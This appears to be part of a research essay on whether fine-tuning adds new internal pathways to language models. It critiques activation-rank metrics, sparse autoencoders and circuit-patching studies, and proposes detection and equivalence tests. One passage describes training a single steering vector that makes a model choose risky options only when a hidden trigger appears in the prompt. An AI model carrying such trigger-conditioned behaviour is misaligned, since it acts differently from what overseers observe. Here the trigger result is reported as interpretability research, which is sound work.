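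In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found a change in routing in two real models, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. They studied multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue in the prompt, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. In both models, the cue raised the probability of the wrong answer more after the final stage of reinforcement learning than after DPO. The researchers then ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, without changing its weights. This moved the effect of suggested answers 61–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level.

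Some random sets of layers in Tulu changed the effect about as much, but those sets included a layer with an important head. Twenty new random sets for each model, which avoided the layers with the main heads, all changed it by less than 30%.

A new pathway may also not show up because its variance is low. Neither measure depends on how strongly later components respond to a direction. In the worked spectrum, one new direction of variance 0.01 raises effective rank by only 0.04%. If a later component multiplies activations along that direction by 100, the result has a variance of 100, as much as the dominant direction. Variance can be a poor guide to importance in real models too. Pythia-1B answered science questions just as well after Li and colleagues removed its ten strongest directions.

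### One vector can change behaviour broadly

If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, centred measures don't detect it, but it can have a large effect on behaviour. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to consistently choose either the risky or the safe option in many invented scenarios. They never labelled the options as risky or safe in the training data, but afterwards the model could describe its own attitude to risk.

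The researchers used a rank-64 adapter in a single layer and recorded the vectors it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the vectors lay along one line. The researchers then trained a single vector in place of the adapter, and it worked at least as well on the risk task.

A constant vector can produce conditional behaviour. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make the model choose the risky option only when the prompt contained a trigger. They added the vector to the last token of every prompt, whether or not it contained the trigger, and the model chose correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind. When they replaced the last token's queries with the base model's, the trigger stopped working. The vector therefore seems to have changed which earlier tokens the model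 attended to.

They call this explanation preliminary, and the model was bad at reporting that it had a trigger. If the explanation is right, the model gained a new route from the trigger to the answer without any change in the last token's covariance at the layer where they added the vector. Later layers could still show a change, so it is worth measuring more than one layer.

Single vectors can also improve performance on harder tasks. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for maths, and the vectors matched full fine-tuning for nearly every combination of model and dataset. The paper takes this as evidence that the base models already had the features they needed. That conclusion depends on the assumption that a steering vector can only amplify existing features, but the trigger experiment suggests that a vector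 can also change how existing components connect.

A vector that reproduces one behaviour doesn't necessarily reproduce everything fine-tuning did. Gupta and colleagues took the average difference between the SFT and base activations at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and added it to the base model. The base model then followed misleading cues on 87% of test items, compared with 78% for the SFT model, and a random vector had no such effect. But without a cue, the altered base model answered only 40% of questions correctly, while the SFT model got 79% right.

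### Similar activations, different features

Similarity between raw activations can be as misleading as a flat effective rank. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports that when separate copies of Gemma 3 1B were fine-tuned on four tasks, the raw activations barely changed direction but the sparse features diverged, most of all in the late layer. For MultiNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the cosine similarity of the sparse features was 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.557 at layer 22.

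The raw cosine similarity could be high even if fine-tuning changed the representations a lot, because the study didn't subtract the mean activation first. Suppose the mean accounts for 96% of the squared length of each activation and stays the same. Fine-tuning could then replace everything that varies from input to input with something unrelated, and the average cosine similarity would still be about 0.96. The study doesn't report how large the mean is, so we can't tell how close Gemma is to this case.

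The study also measured how concentrated the change was. It subtracted the original activations from the fine-tuned ones, centred the differences, and found their principal directions.

| Fine-tuning task | Share of the largest component, layer 7 | Share, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 68% | 17% |
| Tool calling | 75% | 18% |
| Sentence inference | 79% | 33% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 89% | 20% |

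If p₁ is the largest of these shares, the participation ratio of the change must lie between 1/p₁ and 1/p₁². For maths, the ratio is at most 2.2 at layer 7 and between about 6 and 34 at layer 22. The change is therefore spread over fewer directions in the early layer than in the late one.

That doesn't show how many new directions the model uses, since the change could lie entirely inside the base subspace. Centring also removes any constant shift, which may be the most important part of the change. Because the study pools tokens, a small change in the length of a few very long vectors, such as those at attention sinks, could produce much of the largest component at layer 7.

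### Can the base model's dictionary mislead?

A sparse autoencoder trained on the base model can exaggerate a change. The autoencoders in this study set a feature to zero if its input falls below a threshold. Suppose ten features each have an input of 1.05 and a threshold of 1. If fine-tuning lowers five of those inputs to 0.95, a change of less than 10%, those five features switch off, and the cosine similarity between the feature vectors before and after fine-tuning drops to 0.71.

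The autoencoder can also misidentify a change. Its dictionary has no entry for a feature that first appeared during fine-tuning, so it must represent that feature as a mixture of old ones or omit it from its reconstruction. The study found that code-related features made up 25% of the most disrupted features at layer 22 after training on maths, and 40% after training on sentence inference. Fine-tuning may have reused code features for other purposes, as the study suggests, or the autoencoder may have represented new activity using the nearest old features. The samples are small, at 20 features for maths and 10 for sentence inference.

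The results also depended on the size of the dictionary. After training on tool calling, 42.5% of the disrupted features seemed unrelated to any assistant skill when the dictionary was smallest, and 12% when it was largest.

According to the study, any difference in the autoencoder's output must reflect a real change in the activations, because the autoencoder stays fixed. That is correct, but the size and labels of the difference may still be inaccurate. A researcher can check how well the autoencoder reconstructs each model's activations, and train another one on both models together. She can also add random changes of the same size to the base activations, a baseline the study doesn't include. If those changes also lower the similarity of the sparse features to 0.56, the low value is weak evidence of an effect specific to fine-tuning.

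### Does fine-tuning reuse old circuits?

Patching gives more direct evidence about pathways, because it tests how changing a component affects the output. An early study, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), supports both reuse and expansion. It tested whether models could keep track of which object was in which box. In Llama-7B, a circuit of 72 attention heads on its own matched the full model's accuracy of 66%.

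Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%, a 16-point improvement. They still scored 72–73% with every head outside the original circuit disabled. The original circuit accounts for nearly 90% of their accuracy but less than half of the improvement. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in the fine-tuned models, they found 175 heads, including all or nearly all of the original ones.

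A later paper, *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), used maths tasks that the base models did badly at, because fine-tuning is less likely to build anything new for a task that a model can already do. The circuits used mostly the same components before and after fine-tuning, but their connections changed two to three times as much as their components. A new connection between two old components is a new pathway, so a study that only compares lists of heads can miss it.

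In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that circuits move freely during SFT. They tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B and found large changes, mostly in attention, even for tasks the models had already mastered. But their measure sums the absolute changes in the strength of every connection, so strengthening an old circuit also counts as movement.

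The case for reuse is strongest for a few specific behaviours. Gupta and Gupta trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to follow a prompt that contradicts facts the model has memorised (*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, 2026). They disabled one attention head at a time and ranked the heads by effect. In every trained model they tested this way, seven or eight of the top eight heads were also in the starting model's top eight. A control task, recalling facts from memory, shared none of these heads.

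They also found a direction in the model before DPO that separated cases where it followed the prompt from cases where it followed its memory. Subtracting that direction after DPO removed most of the improvement. Adding it to the starting model, at a strength that did no obvious damage, recovered 35% of the improvement. The rest could come from new mechanisms or from existing ones that one direction can't control. Their starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the results don't show that pretraining created these heads.

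For misleading cues, Gupta and colleagues did find the heads in pretrained models. When they copied the base model's query and output weights for those heads into the aligned model, it followed cues about as often as before, so the difference in behaviour must come from other weights. Fine-tuning the base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with cues, was enough to make it follow cues in chat format as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Most of this behaviour depended on the same few heads. The fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing circuit to a new kind of input.

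*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that reuse can have side effects. Models were pretrained on two copying tasks and then trained to refuse one of them. They were more likely to refuse the other task too when both tasks relied on the same circuitry.

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) found that training on worked solutions activated many heads that hadn't been part of the base model's circuits. But a model's performance doesn't necessarily depend on these new heads. When the researchers disabled several of them in a 7-billion-parameter model, its score on a 30-problem maths competition rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem.

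### The same answers by different routes

Two models can also learn the same answers with different internal dependencies. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) fine-tuned two versions of a model to give answers in one of four formats. One version got the request in ordinary language, such as an instruction to use JSON, and the other got a meaningless code. The training answers were identical, and the weight updates were about the same size.

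Zhou then split each model into early and late layers and ran all four combinations of base and fine-tuned parts. Let Δ be how much the fine-tuned late layers favour the correct next token compared with the base late layers. The quantity of interest is

C = Δ with fine-tuned early layers − Δ with base early layers.

C is near zero if the late layers' new ability works just as well on top of the base model's early layers, and positive if it works better with the early layers that changed alongside it. Learning the codes instead of the ordinary instructions raised C by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and C was higher with the codes in all six pairs of runs. (A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities.) So neither the answers a model learns nor the size of its weight update determines how the work is divided among its layers.

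The relevant activations may also occur at only a few tokens. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, swapped the keys and values that the base and fine-tuned models had stored for earlier tokens. Given the fine-tuned model's stored vectors, the base model usually showed habits such as always answering in German, and much of this effect came from a few tokens in the system prompt and chat template. The swap transferred little of skills such as extracting data into JSON, which depended mainly on using the fine-tuned weights to generate the answer.

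Both kinds of change could therefore occur while the value, averaged over every token of ordinary web text, stays flat. These experiments used low-rank adapters at one learning rate. The models relied less on the stored vectors when trained with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning.

### What a flat value can rule out

A flat value can still make a large expansion less likely, as long as the researcher shows that her measurement would have detected one. Suppose she starts with a 30% probability that fine-tuning added ten or more strong directions. If it did, she estimates a 20% chance that compensation hid them and, if compensation didn't, a 5% chance that noise did. She would then get a flat value 24% of the time if fine-tuning added these directions, and 95% of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, a flat value lowers the probability from 30% to 10%. If noise would have hidden half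 of the expansions that compensation didn't hide, a flat value lowers the probability only to 21%.

The same result is much weaker evidence about pathways. As an illustration, if a new pathway leaves the value flat 90% of the time, a flat value lowers the probability of a new pathway only from 50% to 49%. The evidence remains weak whenever most new pathways would leave the value flat.

To find out what her measurement can detect, she can add synthetic directions to the activations she has already stored:

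1. Choose ten random unit vectors perpendicular to the base subspace. If that subspace fills most of the layer, use its ten weakest principal directions instead.
2. For each activation, draw ten independent random numbers with a chosen variance, multiply the vectors by them, and add the results to the activation.
3. Recompute both measures, then repeat with new random numbers and smaller variances.

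For the worked spectrum and unlimited inputs, the test would give these results.

| Variance of each of ten new directions | Share of total variance | Change in effective rank | Change in participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | +17% | +10% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | +2.8% | +1.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.05% | +0.4% | +0.1% |

If values normally differ by 2% between training runs, effective rank can detect ten directions of variance 0.1, but the participation ratio can't. Neither can detect directions of variance 0.01. With real activations, the test includes the effect of a small sample because it uses the same inputs as the original measurement. The researcher should also add the synthetic signal to only some prompts or tokens, since a real feature may be active on just a few of them.

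The test covers only new directions that appear without any other change. To see how easily an offsetting change could hide them, the researcher can add new directions and strengthen the dominant one at the same time.

### Seeds, random updates and an equivalence range

Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds shows how much the result varies by chance. In one run, Gupta and Gupta found that a reinforcement learning method raised the model's rate of following the prompt by 0.036 (p = 0.007). Over four seeds, the average gain was 0.017, and the 95% interval included zero. A change in effective rank from a single run could shrink in the same way, and a flat value could also be a coincidence.

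The noise baseline of random weight changes shows whether a flat value is surprising. If random updates of the same size as the fine-tuning update change the effective rank of the activations by less than 1%, a flat value after fine-tuning may show only that the update was small. Altaf found the same problem with the rank of the weights.

If random updates of the same size as the fine-tuning update change the effective rank of the activations by 15%, but fine-tuning leaves it flat, then fine-tuning has preserved the dimension when most updates of that size would not. The model could still have replaced some of its directions.

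The researcher also needs to say how small a change counts as flat. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough to show that the value is flat. Suppose two fine-tuning runs change effective rank by −5% and +6%. The average change of 0.5% isn't significant, but its 90% confidence interval runs from −34% to +35%.

An equivalence test requires the whole confidence interval for the change to lie inside a range chosen in advance. Suppose five runs give changes of +0.4%, −0.9%, +1.1%, +0.2% and −0.3%. The 90% interval is −0.6% to +0.8%, so the result passes if the range is ±2.8%. Based on the detection test, passing means that, on the worked spectrum, training didn't add ten directions of variance 0.1 or more, unless another change offset their effect on the measure.

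Researchers already use such tests for behaviour. Gan and colleagues chose a range of five percentage points for their agent's success rate, and four of their five best configurations fell inside it. Gupta and Gupta set their range at ±0.044, the gain that a supervised method had achieved over its control, and found that two of their reinforcement learning methods had smaller effects. Their range is easier to justify than a round number because it is based on a known effect.

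### Why a rising value doesn't prove a new pathway

Effective rank and participation ratio can rise even when fine-tuning adds no new direction. If the largest eigenvalue of the example spectrum falls from 100 to 90 and nothing else changes, effective rank rises by 13% and participation ratio by 11%. Adding ten new directions of variance 1 instead would raise them by 17% and 10%, so the two changes would be hard to tell apart from these percentages alone.

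Even when the outside share confirms that the fine-tuned model's activations use new directions, later components may not respond to them, or the directions may duplicate information that the model already used. To test whether they matter, a researcher can remove the new directions from the activations while the model runs and see whether the new behaviour disappears. As a control, she should also try removing other directions that carry the same variance, since removing any large part of an activation can damage a model. If the behaviour disappears only when she removes the new directions, the fine-tuned model depends on them. She would still have to patch components before and after the layer where she removed them to find out which pathway they belong to and whether the base model already had it.
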